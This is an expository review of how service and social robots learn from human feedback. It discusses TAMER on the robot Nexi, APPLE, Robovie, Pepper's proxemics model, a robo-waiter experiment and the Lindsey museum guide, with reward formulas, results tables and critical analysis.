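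### Why TAMER ignores future reward

TAMER compares actions only by the approval each would earn immediately, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone chose this because they assume the trainer has already considered the eventual outcome.

Another reason, a practical one, is that people give more reward than punishment, as the trainers in Sophie's Kitchen did. Suppose a trainer gives +1 whenever a robot moves towards a table and −0.5 whenever it backs away. The robot can earn 0.5 per round trip for as long as it moves back and forth, while arriving ends the task and the rewards. A robot that values all future reward equally will therefore never arrive, but one with γ at 0 compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and −0.5, and moves forward.

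Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops "positive circuits". They asked people to train a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one positive circuit. The robots did best with low values of γ and very badly as γ approached 1. Earlier teams seem to have run into the problem without identifying it, since several programs that learned from people used a γ of 0.7 or 0.75. When a programmer writes the reward, γ is rarely below 0.9.

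With γ at 0, the robot ignores future reward, so the trainer has to "micromanage" it, as Knox and Stone put it. The maze had 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 moves. The trainer has to make the right move score highest in every square along the route, and the robot never learns where the route leads. If something blocks the way, the trainer has to start teaching again from that point. A robot that counted future reward could learn from much less guidance, such as −1 for every move until it arrives, and could find a new route by itself.

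Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, got this to work in 2013 with their VI-TAMER program, with γ set to 0.99. They removed the incentive to avoid the goal by sending the robot straight back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that rewards continued. The program also recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move. When a second version concentrated its updates on squares near the robot, performance fell. This is discouraging for robots in real rooms, where there are far too many possible situations to recalculate the value of every one.

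Keeping a distance is easier to teach with TAMER than bringing coffee, because the right action depends only on where the object is now. To teach a robot to bring coffee, the trainer would have to approve or disapprove of the approach, the stop and the turn of the tray separately.

### Why training sessions failed

Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer saw one thing while the program recorded another.

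One cause was the delay between the program choosing a new action and Nexi's wheels responding. In the example above, suppose the program switched to the right turn at 9.4 seconds but Nexi visibly kept rolling forward until 9.9. A trainer who presses +1 at 10.0 is approving of the forward movement, but the program assigns two thirds of the credit to the turn. Knox and colleagues therefore lengthened the actions, to 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the rest, so that the trainer had time to see and judge each one.

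The most common cause was that the system lost track of the object. When the object left the cameras' range, the program kept using its last known position. The trainer could still see the object and judged Nexi by its actual position. If he rewarded Nexi for turning towards it, the program recorded approval for turning towards the object's old position. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost the object.

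The alarm seems to have made a large difference. According to UT Austin's *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER*, a chronological list of the sessions, Nexi learned "go to" first and then failed three times to learn magnetic control. After the alarm was added, it learned the other four behaviours, including magnetic control, in four consecutive sessions.

Conversational distance took about a third as long to train as "go to", although the two tasks differ only in where the robot stops. But the trainer taught it later, with the alarm, a better teaching strategy and an extra half day of practice, so the shorter time is weak evidence of which behaviour is easier to learn.

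A restaurant robot would face the same difficulty whenever it lost sight of a customer behind a pillar. It would need a way to tell her that it could not use her feedback properly, and an alarm would be unsuitable while people are eating.

### An expert trainer and a movable object

Knox, the first author, did all the training. He had developed TAMER, so he knew what delay it assumed and which two numbers it used to describe the scene. MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement* says the system is for "ordinary, non-technical users", but no such user trained Nexi in the study.

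Some evidence from simulation suggests that they could have. In Knox and Stone's 2009 experiments, nine people trained TAMER programs to play Tetris. By the third game, these programs cleared 66 rows on average, while the other learning programs cleared five or fewer, though some of those cleared hundreds of thousands after many more games. Nineteen other people trained a simulated car to climb a hill, and the four without a background in computer science did at least as well as the rest. But Knox and Stone told these trainers what counted as a good score, and nobody can give a customer the correct score for how close a robot should stand.

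Training with an object also leaves out the person whose comfort is at stake. Knox judged the two-foot distance by watching, and nobody stood in the object's place to say whether it felt right or to lean back if it didn't. Nexi couldn't move backwards, so it couldn't have backed away to restore the distance if a person had stepped closer.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, report an earlier trial that was closer to the real situation. Nexi learned to keep its distance from the trainer in person, and in that version it could reverse. But it did so only along a single line, and they present the result as a proof of concept. The 2013 paper gives training times and maps of the predicted rewards, but not how far from the object Nexi stopped. Two feet is therefore the distance Knox was aiming for, and it is unclear how accurately Nexi kept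 to it.

### Later versions of TAMER

Knox, Stone and Breazeal noticed in 2012 that a bad action wasted more time than the action itself took, because Nexi then had to get back to where it had been. They built a prototype in which the robot says its next action aloud, such as "left" or "right", while carrying out the current one. Two extra buttons let the trainer judge the announcement. Judging actions before they happen is one way to teach the prohibitions that worry Malle and colleagues without the robot breaking them first. Knox and colleagues had not yet compared training with and without the announcements when they described the prototype.

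Deep TAMER (2018) uses a deep neural network as its reward model and can learn from images in short training sessions. GUIDE (2024) lets the trainer give a continuous rating instead of separate presses. Unlike TAMER, it uses the ratings as ordinary reward, and it trains a model to supply them after the trainer leaves. Trainers' standards change, so the same rating in GUIDE can mean different things early and late in a session. Pref-GUIDE (2025) therefore compares only ratings given within a short time of each other and learns from which was higher.

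Researchers still disagree about what a press means. COACH, a rival method, treats it as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the robot's current behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods as recognising that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. That part of TAMER has held up better than its simple reward model.

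### APPLE: choosing a planner's settings

Nexi had to learn from scratch when to turn and when to move. Many working robots already have a navigation planner, a program that steers them to a destination without hitting anything. Its settings, such as top speed and the margin around obstacles, affect how the robot drives, and an expert normally adjusts them for each new place. In *APPLE*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used evaluative feedback to choose these settings and left the driving to the planner. (This is not the Wang who tested SARL among volunteers.) A trainer's mistake can make the robot drive badly, but the planner still checks for collisions.

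APPLE works much like TAMER. A neural network receives the direction of the goal and 720 laser measurements of the surroundings. It predicts the feedback the trainer would give to each of several stored groups of settings, and the robot switches to the group with the highest prediction. One group allows 1.91 m/s for open spaces, while another limits the robot to 0.26 m/s and shrinks the margin to 2 cm for tight gaps. A second version can choose any value within a range for each setting. Both versions ignore future reward, for the same reason as TAMER.

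Wang, Xiao and colleagues first trained APPLE on 250 simulated obstacle courses and tested it on 50 others. A formula stood in for the trainer and rewarded speed towards the goal. It supplied 2.5 million pieces of feedback at one per second, which would take a person 29 days without a break. Feedback with three levels worked significantly better than feedback with two. Finer scales mostly added little, though the second version gained from a continuous scale. The formula's feedback was always immediate and consistent, so these results show how much detail the program can use, but not how much a person can reliably give.

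For the physical test, one of the researchers followed a small wheeled robot through an obstacle course for ten runs, which took about half an hour, and pressed a button when he thought it was driving badly. The program recorded a judgement twice a second and counted no press as approval. The original TAMER learned nothing when the trainer gave no feedback, since the trainer might have stopped paying attention. Counting no press as approval worked here, with a researcher who was watching closely.

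The table gives the average time in seconds over five runs. APPLI is a related method that learns from people who take over the controls when the robot gets into trouble.

| How the robot chose its settings | Training course | New course |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default settings | 143.1 | 150.5 |
| APPLI | 79.8 | 86.4 |
| APPLE | 75.2 | 83.9 |

APPLE nearly halved the default times, but evaluative feedback accounts for only a small part of this. Feedback helped the robot choose among five groups of settings, but four of them came from APPLI, where people had produced them by taking the controls. APPLE's lead over APPLI was 4.6 seconds on the training course and 2.5 on the new one, about the same size as the variation between its own runs or smaller. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also found that APPLE usually fails to learn unless it starts with reasonably good settings.

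The trainer was teaching speed rather than social norms, and there were no people on the course. The robot could not tell from its laser measurements whether it was passing a diner or a pillar. The same method might teach a robot to slow down and keep a wider margin among tables, if one of the stored groups allowed it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues left a study with trainers of varying expertise to future work.

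*APPLV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the latest method in the family, doesn't use a trainer's feedback. An AI model that handles both images and text chooses the planner's settings. It learns from an expert's rules and from the choices of an earlier program, and can then improve through reinforcement learning in simulation. Lu and colleagues argue that the earlier methods, including APPLE, cope poorly with unfamiliar surroundings. They replace the trainer's feedback with a hand-written reward that has terms for progress, collisions, time and clearance from obstacles, but none for how people feel about the robot's driving.

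## Laboratory experiments with service robots that learn from the person served

Knox taught the robot Nexi to keep a conversational distance by watching the gap between the robot and an object. In three other laboratory experiments, the person the robot approached was also the trainer, so anyone who felt crowded gave the feedback themselves. Robovie learned from the person's small body movements, Pepper from spoken answers, and a robot waiter from either facial expressions or speech.

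### Robovie: six settings learned from body movements

Someone who finds a robot too close often shifts or looks away without saying anything. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human–Robot Interaction*, used such reactions to adjust Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie had ten preprogrammed behaviours for interacting with people, and had to learn how to perform them for the person in front of it by adjusting six settings. Three were distances, one each for behaviours in Hall's intimate, personal and social zones. The others were how much of the time the robot met the person's gaze, how fast it gestured and when it began a gesture.

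The reward came from two measurements of implicit feedback. It increased with how long the person looked at the robot's face and decreased with how far they moved during a behaviour. This assumes that a comfortable person stands still and pays attention. A step back suggests that the robot is too close, and a step forward that it is too far away.

Robovie searched for better settings with a *policy gradient* method. Unlike Q-learning, this method keeps only the current settings and shifts them slightly in whichever direction seems to raise the reward. Suppose Robovie keeps a personal distance of 100 cm. It tries several slightly different combinations of settings, some at 110 cm and some at 90 cm, with the other settings varied at random. If the reward averages 0.6 at 110 cm and 0.4 at 90 cm, the robot increases its usual distance a little. It adjusts the other settings from the same trials,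 then repeats the process from the new combination.

Random variation lets the robot adjust all six settings at once, because when it compares the two averages for one setting, the effects of the other five tend to cancel out. With only a few trials, they don't cancel completely. If the person steps aside to put down a bag while the robot is at 110 cm, the average for that distance drops, and the robot may move closer when it should have moved away.

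Mitsunaga and colleagues ran a pilot study with twelve people. The results suggested that Robovie could adapt to individual preferences, but it did not succeed with everyone. The reward is likely to mislead the robot about people whose comfort doesn't show in the two measurements. Someone may wander about happily, for example, or stare at the robot because she is wary of it. If the robot is rewarded when she stares, it will keep doing whatever caused the staring.

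In *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Gunes and Churamani (2023) advise researchers to study how people express a feeling in a given setting before deciding what to measure. They describe an experiment in which 30 people played a memory game in virtual reality and on a desktop computer. The researchers measured heart activity at the chest and muscle activity in the arm used for play. When the game became difficult, the tension showed in the other hand, which was resting in the player's lap without a sensor.

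### Pepper: a model of personal space

Patompak, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Proxemics for Personalized Human-Robot Social Interaction*, had Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics, ask people about its distance from them. The robot had to visit everyone in a room and stop between two boundaries around each person. The inner boundary encloses the person's private area, where the robot makes them uncomfortable. Beyond the outer boundary, the person finds it hard to interact with the robot. The CADRL formula has no equivalent of the outer boundary, since a robot trained on it never loses points for staying too far from people.

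Pepper plans its route with a map that assigns a cost to every point in the room. The cost is the total discomfort people would feel if the robot stood there. For one person, in simplified form, the discomfort is

*f* = *A* exp(−*x*²/2σ₁² − *y*²/2σ₂²)

where *x* is the robot's distance in front of or behind the person, *y* is its distance to one side, and *A* is the greatest possible discomfort. The widths σ₁ and σ₂ set how quickly discomfort fades in each direction. (The paper prints a sign that would make discomfort grow with distance to the side. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.)

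If *A* is 1 and Pepper stands one metre to the side, the discomfort is 0.14 when σ₂ is 0.5 m and 0.46 when σ₂ is 0.8 m. Pepper's estimate of σ₂ therefore largely determines how much room it leaves beside someone.

Pepper estimates σ₂ with *fuzzy logic*, in which something can belong partly to several categories. Patompak and colleagues wrote 12 rules that assign each person an area based on the person's sex, their distance from the robot and how well they know it. Each area has its own range of widths.

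| Relationship to the robot | Man, near | Man, far | Woman, near | Woman, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Near personal | Near personal | Far personal | Far personal |
| Acquaintance | Far personal | Far personal | Social | Public |
| Stranger | Social | Public | Social | Public |

The robot Pepper receives a number for each person's relationship to it, low for familiar people and high for strangers. Each of the three relationship categories has a bell-shaped curve, and the curve's height at the person's number shows how strongly they belong to that category. The curves for acquaintances and strangers are initially centred at 0.5 and 1, so a man with the number 0.65 counts as an acquaintance with a strength of 0.61 and as a stranger with a strength of 0.07. If learning moves the centres to 0.3 and 0.8, the two strengths swap, and Pepper allows him mainly a social area instead of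 a far personal one when he is nearby.

Learning changes only the centres of the three curves. The 12 hand-written rules that describe the norm stay fixed, so feedback cannot correct a bad rule. The rules give women more space than men unless the person is a stranger. They also treat female acquaintances exactly like female strangers, so the shift that gives the man more room has no effect for a woman with the same score.

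### Tuning the model by R-learning

Pepper adjusts the three centres by *R-learning*, a relative of Q-learning. The state is the current position of the centres, and an action can move a centre up by 0.1, move it down by 0.1 or leave it alone. The robot redraws its map, plans a new route, visits people and receives a reward. It then changes its estimate for the action by a fraction of

δ = *R* − *R̄* + max *Q*(*S*′, ·) − *Q*(*S*, *a*).

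Here *R* is the latest reward, *R̄* is a running average of rewards, *Q*(*S*, *a*) is the old estimate for the action, and max *Q*(*S*′, ·) is the estimate for the best action available from the new position. If the average is 2, the latest reward is 3 and all the estimates are still zero, then δ is 1 and the estimate for that action rises. (The paper adds the average reward, but standard R-learning subtracts it.)

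Patompak and colleagues chose R-learning, which has no discount factor, because they wanted every encounter to count equally over a long period. This choice avoids the coffee robot's problem with the discount factor, but the designers still have to decide how to weigh people's comfort against the robot's other aims.

In simulation, Patompak and colleagues calculated the reward as

*R* = *k*₁*I* / (*k*₂*U* + *c*)

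where *I* is the "interaction degree", a measure of how easily people can interact with the robot, and *U* is the "unacceptable degree", a measure of their discomfort. The designers set the weights *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the constant *c* prevents division by zero. Because the formula divides by discomfort, a small discomfort can matter a great deal. With both weights at 1 and *c* at 0.1, a route with an interaction degree of 6 and an unacceptable degree of 0.2 scores 20. Raising both by 0.2 lowers the score to 12.4.

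The simulated robot improved on both measures:

| People in the room | Interaction degree before learning | After | Unacceptable degree before learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.68 | 5.79 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 7.61 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 5.27 | 6.66 | 3.41 | 1.00 |

Discomfort fell by between 71% and 88%. Interaction improved by 37% with four people but by only 2% with three. The robot did about as well when four people faced into a group as when they faced outwards. In every case, the average error in its map fell to zero.

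The simulation made perfect accuracy fairly easy to reach. The simulated people felt discomfort exactly as the robot's model describes, with the centres at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Pepper started with the centres at 0, 0.5 and 1 and with curves of the correct widths, so it had to move one centre by one step and the other two by two steps each. The simulation therefore shows that R-learning can find a few missing numbers when the designers have otherwise described people correctly, but it doesn't test whether their description is correct.

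### Asking five people

Patompak and colleagues then tried the method with a physical Pepper robot and five people. The researchers supplied each person's sex and relationship with the robot. Pepper asked the person a question and used the spoken answer as the reward.

The reward had separate parts for interaction and discomfort, so the robot could determine which way to move. If it stood too far away, it got a negative reward for interaction and a positive one for respecting personal space. If it stood too close, the signs were reversed.

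Pepper began too far from four of the five people and too close to the fifth, but it ended up between the two boundaries for all five. Because the boundaries differed from person to person, a single fixed distance would have suited at least some people poorly.

When Pepper was far away and the person barely responded, the program counted this as negative feedback on the interaction. This reverses APPLE's rule that silence means approval. The program's rule makes sense if everyone in the room wants to talk to the robot, but in a restaurant, the robot would move closer to a diner who ignored it because she was deep in conversation.

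Speech can also introduce noise that explicit feedback usually avoids, because a program can mishear or misinterpret a spoken answer. Akalin and Loutfi describe explicit feedback as noiseless because, in the studies they survey, it reaches the program as a number from a button, a screen or a touch sensor.

The experiment did not compare the learning system with a Pepper that kept its original settings or one that moved until the person said "stop", so it cannot show whether the fuzzy model and R-learning did better than a much simpler procedure. Patompak and colleagues also do not report session lengths or participants' ratings, so it is unclear how many questions people had to answer or whether they found the process tiresome.

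### The robo-waiter: crowd labels first, customers second

*Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* (McQuillin, Churamani and Gunes, 2022) compared robots that learned from their customers with robots that didn't. The humanoid waiter had to learn how to approach a customer, including where to position itself and how to move.

Training had two stages. In the first, people answered an online survey about the robot's approach behaviours, and the researchers used their answers to label a set of examples. A reinforcement learning program trained on these labels until it had a policy that the respondents would consider socially appropriate. In the second, the robot served a customer and adjusted this policy using the customer's reactions.

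The first stage greatly reduces how much the customer has to teach the robot. For example, a robot that can choose among four distances, three directions and two speeds has 24 ways to approach. In the laboratory, each version of the waiter carried out only four tasks with each person. A robot that starts from the crowd's answers only has to correct the details, whereas one that starts with no information would spend nearly all of those tasks trying approaches at random, some of them unpleasant.

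The two stages also correspond roughly to Malle and colleagues' distinction between norms and preferences. Answers from many people indicate what is generally acceptable, although these people judged the robot online and it never approached them in person. One customer's reaction may reflect only her own taste. A restaurant robot that kept everything it learned from her would treat the next customer according to the first customer's preferences, so it would probably have to return to the crowd's policy at each new table.

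McQuillin and colleagues tested four versions of the waiter:

- a control version that behaved at random;
- the pre-trained version, which used the crowd's policy and did not adapt;
- an explicit version, which started from the crowd's policy and learned from the customer's spoken replies;
- an implicit version, which started from the same policy and learned from the customer's *facial affect*, meaning the feelings that software infers from a face.

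Twenty-one people took part, and each met all four versions. This design suits a small experiment because people differ widely in how much they like robots, and someone who gives every robot high marks raises all four averages equally.

### What the customers preferred

Participants rated both adaptive versions as more enjoyable and more sociable than the pre-trained and random versions, and considered the adaptive robots' positions more appropriate. The comparison with the pre-trained version is the important one, since it is easy to do better than a robot that behaves at random. It suggests that customers can, within a few tasks, improve on a policy that already reflects what a crowd considers polite.

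The two adaptive versions differed most in how adaptable they seemed. Gunes and Churamani, who both worked on the experiment, report that people preferred the explicit version and rated it significantly higher for understanding what they said and adapting to it. Gunes and Churamani conclude that in task-based interactions such as waiting at tables, adapting to affect is not enough, and the robot also needs explicit feedback about the task.

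A customer can tell the robot in words what to correct, but her facial expression may have nothing to do with its service. If she laughs because the robot stopped in a silly place, a program that rewards happy faces will train it to stop there again.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the argument. According to McQuillin and colleagues' supplementary results, the system recorded both spoken and facial feedback during all four tasks with every version, but it learned from speech only in the explicit version and from faces only in the implicit one. People therefore gave spoken feedback to robots that could not learn from it, and they were unlikely to rate those robots highly for adapting to what they said.

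This part of the result shows that people notice when a robot disregards their words. It doesn't show that facial affect is a poor guide to where a waiter should stand, and the implicit version improved on the pre-trained one in enjoyment, sociability and positioning. "Insufficient" is a fair description if customers expect a waiter to respond when they speak, as most probably do. The comparison also depends on how well the software interpreted faces and speech, and faces are often hard to read.

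It is also unclear why people liked the adaptive robots. They may have preferred the positions those robots learned, or they may have enjoyed seeing a robot respond to them. The random version shows that a change in behaviour is not enough by itself, but its changes had no connection with what the customer did. A more informative control would be a robot that adapts to feedback recorded from a previous customer, so that its behaviour changes in plausible ways but not in response to the person present. If people liked it as much as the adaptive versions, the learning itself would matter less than the ratings suggest.

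### Session length, novelty and questionnaires

The three experiments used quite different evidence to show that their robots had learned.

| Robot | People | Feedback | Comparison | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie | 12 | Movement and gaze | Each person's preferences | Settings closer to those preferences |
| Pepper | 5 | Spoken answers | Its own starting distance | Final distance between the two boundaries |
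| Robo-waiter | 21 | Spoken replies or facial affect | Pre-trained and random versions | Participants' ratings |

The robo-waiter study has the strongest comparison but relies most on questionnaires. Ratings are the natural way to find out whether someone enjoyed being served, and no sensor measures sociability. However, participants who have just watched a robot try to please them may rate it generously out of kindness. The Pepper study's final distances are easy to check against the boundaries, but they don't show whether people enjoyed the visit. An experiment could record ratings alongside something people do without being asked, such as moving their chair or sending the robot away.

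Short sessions favour a robot that learns quickly from a few clear signals. A robot that learns from speech can use a single complaint, while Robovie's search has to average over several trials before adjusting anything. The robo-waiter had only four tasks per version, so its explicit version may have had an advantage that would shrink over a month of regular visits. People also tire of giving explicit feedback, which is one reason Gunes and Churamani give for learning from faces.

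Novelty could affect all three results, because people are often excited by their first encounter with a robot and the excitement fades. Participants in the robo-waiter study had 16 tasks, so the last version they met was much less novel than the first. Researchers can keep this from favouring one version by varying the order between participants, but the ratings still come from people who are new to the robot. A regular customer might care less about whether the robot seems sociable and more about whether it remembers where to stop. Testing this would require following participants for weeks, which none of the three experiments did.

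### When adapting helps and when it doesn't

Other experiments that Gunes and Churamani discuss suggest that the benefit of adaptation depends on the task. Churamani and colleagues tested three versions of a robotic wellbeing coach with 20 people. One followed a script, another adapted to people's affect in the same way for everyone, and the third kept adjusting to the individual. Participants clearly preferred the third and rated it significantly better at understanding how they felt.

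This coach adapted on the basis of affect, the kind of signal that Gunes and Churamani consider insufficient for a waiter. The results are compatible because a coach is supposed to respond to how someone feels, while a waiter mainly has to know what the customer wants done, which her feelings indicate only indirectly.

Adapting to a person can also make a robot worse. Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to let a robot tutor find the supportive remarks that worked best for each person. People solved logic puzzles more efficiently with a robot that varied its remarks than with one that settled on a particular kind, and they also preferred the robot with varied remarks. Most reward-based programs learn a person's favourite behaviour and then repeat it. This may be fine for a stopping distance, which people presumably want to stay the same, but not for conversation.

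Kennedy and colleagues found that children did not learn significantly more about prime numbers when the robot teaching them also behaved socially and adapted to them. Being responsive does not necessarily make a robot better at its main job, so in the robo-waiter study, the ratings of the robot's positioning are more relevant to service than the ratings of its sociability.

### Combining speech and unspoken reactions

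The robo-waiter study kept explicit and implicit feedback apart to compare them. Gunes and Churamani suggest that a reward combining the two might work better. A simple version would add a score for the customer's facial expression to a score for their words, but the designers would have to choose the weights, and the right weights may differ between customers. No fixed weighting would correctly interpret every customer who says "that's fine" while leaning away.

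Later systems have used both kinds of feedback. *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots* (Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues, 2024) presents a reinforcement learning system that chooses activities to suit each user. It can ask users for their opinion of an activity or estimate it from how they interact. Preferences vary between users and can change, so the robot has to learn about each person separately. Credit assignment is easier when choosing an activity than when approaching a table, because an opinion about a whole activity doesn't have to be matched to one movement among many.

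In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a researcher at Yale, objects that the human teacher in experiments often has no task except to give the robot explicit feedback. A customer who is eating or talking will not stop to press a button each time the robot approaches. The customer's reactions require no extra effort, but the robot has to interpret them in light of what the customer is doing.

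Candon's dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, introduces a model that learns from both kinds of feedback and from information about the social situation. It also contributes REACT, a database that pairs people's reactions with their evaluations over time in two kinds of interaction. Such data could help with the weighting problem, because a program can learn from them which reactions tend to accompany good or bad evaluations instead of relying on a designer's guess.

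A related project at the University of Southampton combines facial expression, body pose and speech, and has tested its methods with people and two robots, TIAGo and Pepper. It focuses on understanding and reducing users' frustration while the robot learns each person's preferences. It also constrains the robot's decisions so that the robot can learn about a person without trying everything.

Other recent work addresses parts of the problem that the three earlier experiments simplified. Participants in the Pepper experiment answered the robot's questions, but restaurant customers are usually talking to someone else. *Signaling Human Intentions to Service Robots* (2025) examines the social cues people use to communicate with a service robot during an in-person conversation. A robot waiter needs to recognise these cues before it can learn from them, since a glance or a raised hand may be a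 request for service, feedback on its behaviour or part of the conversation.

Robovie could change the speed and timing of its gestures but not the gestures themselves. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses large language models to generate gestures for Pepper and improves them through repeated rounds of human feedback. This gives people far more options than six settings, but also more to judge, because a new gesture can be rude in ways that a slower or faster version of an approved one cannot.

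## Observations of robots deployed in public places

Everyone who met Robovie, Pepper or the robot waiter had agreed to take part in an experiment, but museum visitors and pedestrians have not. If a robot annoys them, they can walk off, complain or kick it. A guide robot in an English museum spent eight weeks learning from visitors' reactions. Delivery robots encounter far more members of the public on pavements, but their operators have not disclosed any way for passers-by's reactions to affect the robots' training.

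### A museum guide with four fixed tours

Lindsey is a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and a moving head. It guides visitors round the archaeological gallery of The Collection, a free museum in Lincoln. Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) let the robot change its own tours, as they describe in *Learning on the Job*.

The robot offers four tours that the researchers devised with the museum's staff, on death, tools, religion and art. The death tour has six exhibits and the others have five. Visitors choose a tour on the touchscreen and can stop it or leave at any time. Nobody tells them how to behave.

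From 2019, Lindsey gave these tours by visiting the exhibits in a fixed order and letting visitors choose at each one whether to hear more. The robot gave more than 2,300 tours in 103 days of operation, but only about 18% of them reached the end.

### Engagement as a reward

Lindsey's reward is based on images from its camera. About once a second, a program uses them to estimate how engaged the people in view are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Del Duchetto and Hanheide's examples, a girl looking elsewhere gets a low score, a man photographing the robot gets a medium one, and a man looking at the robot's screen gets a high one.

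The program averages these scores over each action, such as describing an exhibit, and sorts the average into low, medium or high. It then draws the reward at random from the matching third of the scale. The average reward is therefore 1/6 for a low-scoring action, 1/2 for a medium one and 5/6 for a high one.

This feedback is implicit, since the visitors aren't trying to teach the robot. Credit assignment is also easy, because Lindsey's actions last from seconds to minutes and each gets the average of the scores recorded during it. Nexi's program, by contrast, had to determine which of several short movements a button press referred to.

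### Exploring in front of visitors

A robot that learns by trial and error in a museum makes its errors in front of visitors. Del Duchetto and Hanheide limited the possible errors with a table of permitted next actions, which in simplified form looks like this:

| What Lindsey has just done | What it may do next |
|---|---|
| Introduced the tour | Lead visitors to any exhibit on the tour |
| Led visitors to an exhibit | Describe that exhibit |
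| Described an exhibit | Give more detail, go to an exhibit not yet visited, or end the tour |
| Given more detail | Go to an exhibit not yet visited, or end the tour |

Hard limits, rather than penalties, prevent the robot from describing an exhibit before reaching it, introducing the tour at the end or taking people to the same display case twice.

The table still allows 3,840 different complete tours on a single theme, because the five exhibits can be visited in 120 orders and the robot can add or omit extra detail at each stop. If the robot gave about 22 tours a day, as in 2019, it would have roughly 900 tours to learn from after eight weeks of opening five days a week, spread over four themes.

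With so little data, the robot has to choose carefully what to try. Its algorithm, *upper confidence bound value iteration* (UCBVI), estimates the worth of each action as

*Q* = *r* + *b* + *V*

where *r* is the reward, *V* is the total the robot can expect from the rest of the tour, and *b* is a bonus for actions it knows little about. There is no discount factor, so a reward at the last exhibit counts as much as one at the first. The bonus is

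*b* = √(1/*N* + (*H* − *h*)/(σ*N*)).

Here *N* is the number of times the robot has taken the action in that situation, *H* − *h* is the number of steps left, and σ, which the researchers set to 20, controls the size of the bonus. With ten steps left, an action the robot has tried once gets a bonus of 1.22, more than the maximum reward for a single action. After 100 tries the bonus falls to 0.12, so the robot judges the action almost entirely on its results.

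The principle is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The robot treats a little-known action as a good one until experience shows otherwise. If the action works, the robot has found something better, and if it doesn't, the robot soon stops choosing it as the bonus shrinks.

Del Duchetto and Hanheide started the algorithm with records of thousands of fixed tours, so the old order carried almost no bonus and the robot tried alternatives immediately. They also noticed that, because of how they had set the starting estimates, the robot preferred actions it had tried a few times to ones it had never tried. This was useful because its behaviour changed in stages, with each new action repeated over several tours before the robot tried another.

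### Eight weeks of learning and two weeks without it

The museum deployment stopped in 2020 because of COVID and resumed in December 2021 with the learning algorithm controlling the robot. After eight weeks, the researchers switched the robot back to the fixed tours for two weeks.

During the learning phase, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than before, and the share of tours that reached the end rose by over 30%. Both figures fell to about their old levels when the fixed tours resumed. If the 30% is a relative increase on the original 18%, about 23% of tours reached the end, so most visitors still left early.

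The final two weeks are important evidence that the improvement did not simply reflect people's pleasure at being out after the lockdowns. A general change of mood would not have vanished in the week when the researchers changed the software. But two weeks is a short comparison, and the learning phase included the Christmas holidays, when visitors may have had more time.

It is harder to say which part of the new behaviour kept people on the tour, because the robot could now both reorder the exhibits and decide when to give more detail. The learned art tour took different routes depending on how engaged the visitors seemed, which suggests that the robot was responding to them, but variety alone might have had some effect. A robot that shuffled the exhibits at random would have been a good control for this.

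By early 2022 the robot had explored about 13% of the possible combinations of situation and action. It tried many new combinations in the first week, then fewer, at a steady rate, in later weeks. Some situations are also beyond the robot's control, because they arise only if visitors react in a particular way. Del Duchetto and Hanheide simulated five more weeks, in which the robot found fewer and fewer new combinations. They don't think complete exploration is practical in a real museum. The policy is therefore the best the robot had found so far, and an untried tour may well be better.

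### Longer tours and lower engagement

Measured engagement was lower during the learning phase than during either the earlier tours or the two weeks that followed, even though the algorithm was supposed to increase it.

Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made it harder for the program to detect engagement. The timing is consistent with this, because English law required masks in most indoor public places from 10 December 2021 to 27 January 2022. That period included most of the learning phase but none of the two weeks after the phase ended.

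But the reward could have produced the same pattern without any masks. Suppose a visitor's engagement is 0.8 at the first exhibit, 0.7 at the second and 0.6 at the third, and then she leaves. Her average is 0.7 and her total is 2.1. If the robot persuades her to stay for two more exhibits, at 0.5 and 0.4, her average drops to 0.6 but her total rises to 3.0. The algorithm maximises the total, so it favours the longer tour despite the lower average.

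Every reward is positive, and Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that this favours long tours. Five actions in front of a bored visitor earn as much on average as one action in front of a fascinated one. The robot can end the tour after any exhibit, but ending it early only forfeits the reward from the remaining exhibits. Mostly positive rewards caused a similar problem for Knox and Stone's simulated robots, which kept going round in circles. Lindsey can't circle because the table excludes second visits to an exhibit, but it can keep going until the exhibits run out.

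The main measures of success, exhibits seen and tours completed, also measure tour length. An algorithm with a built-in preference for longer tours did well on them, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reading visitors' engagement. Subtracting 1/2 from every reward would help to find out. The robot would then lose 1/3 of a point per action with a bored visitor and get nothing with a moderately engaged one, which would give it a reason to let bored visitors go.

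### Whether engagement measures good manners

A norm is something a community demands. People expect a guide to notice when they have had enough, to ask before starting a lecture and to avoid blocking a display case that someone else is looking at, but no community demands that a guide be fascinating. An engagement score captures, at best, the first of these expectations.

It can also score good behaviour as bad. A visitor bending over a stone axe is doing what the tour is meant to encourage, but on the robot's camera she may seem to be looking away. A visitor who stares at the robot because it has just rolled too close may get a high score. Robovie had the same problem with wary people.

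The engagement score does predict whether visitors stay. On the fixed tours, low engagement at the first exhibit went with a 20% drop in the chance that visitors would continue. Staying on a tour is fairly good evidence that people don't mind it, because Lindsey's visitors evidently felt no duty to be polite to the robot. More than four fifths of the early tours were abandoned or cut short.

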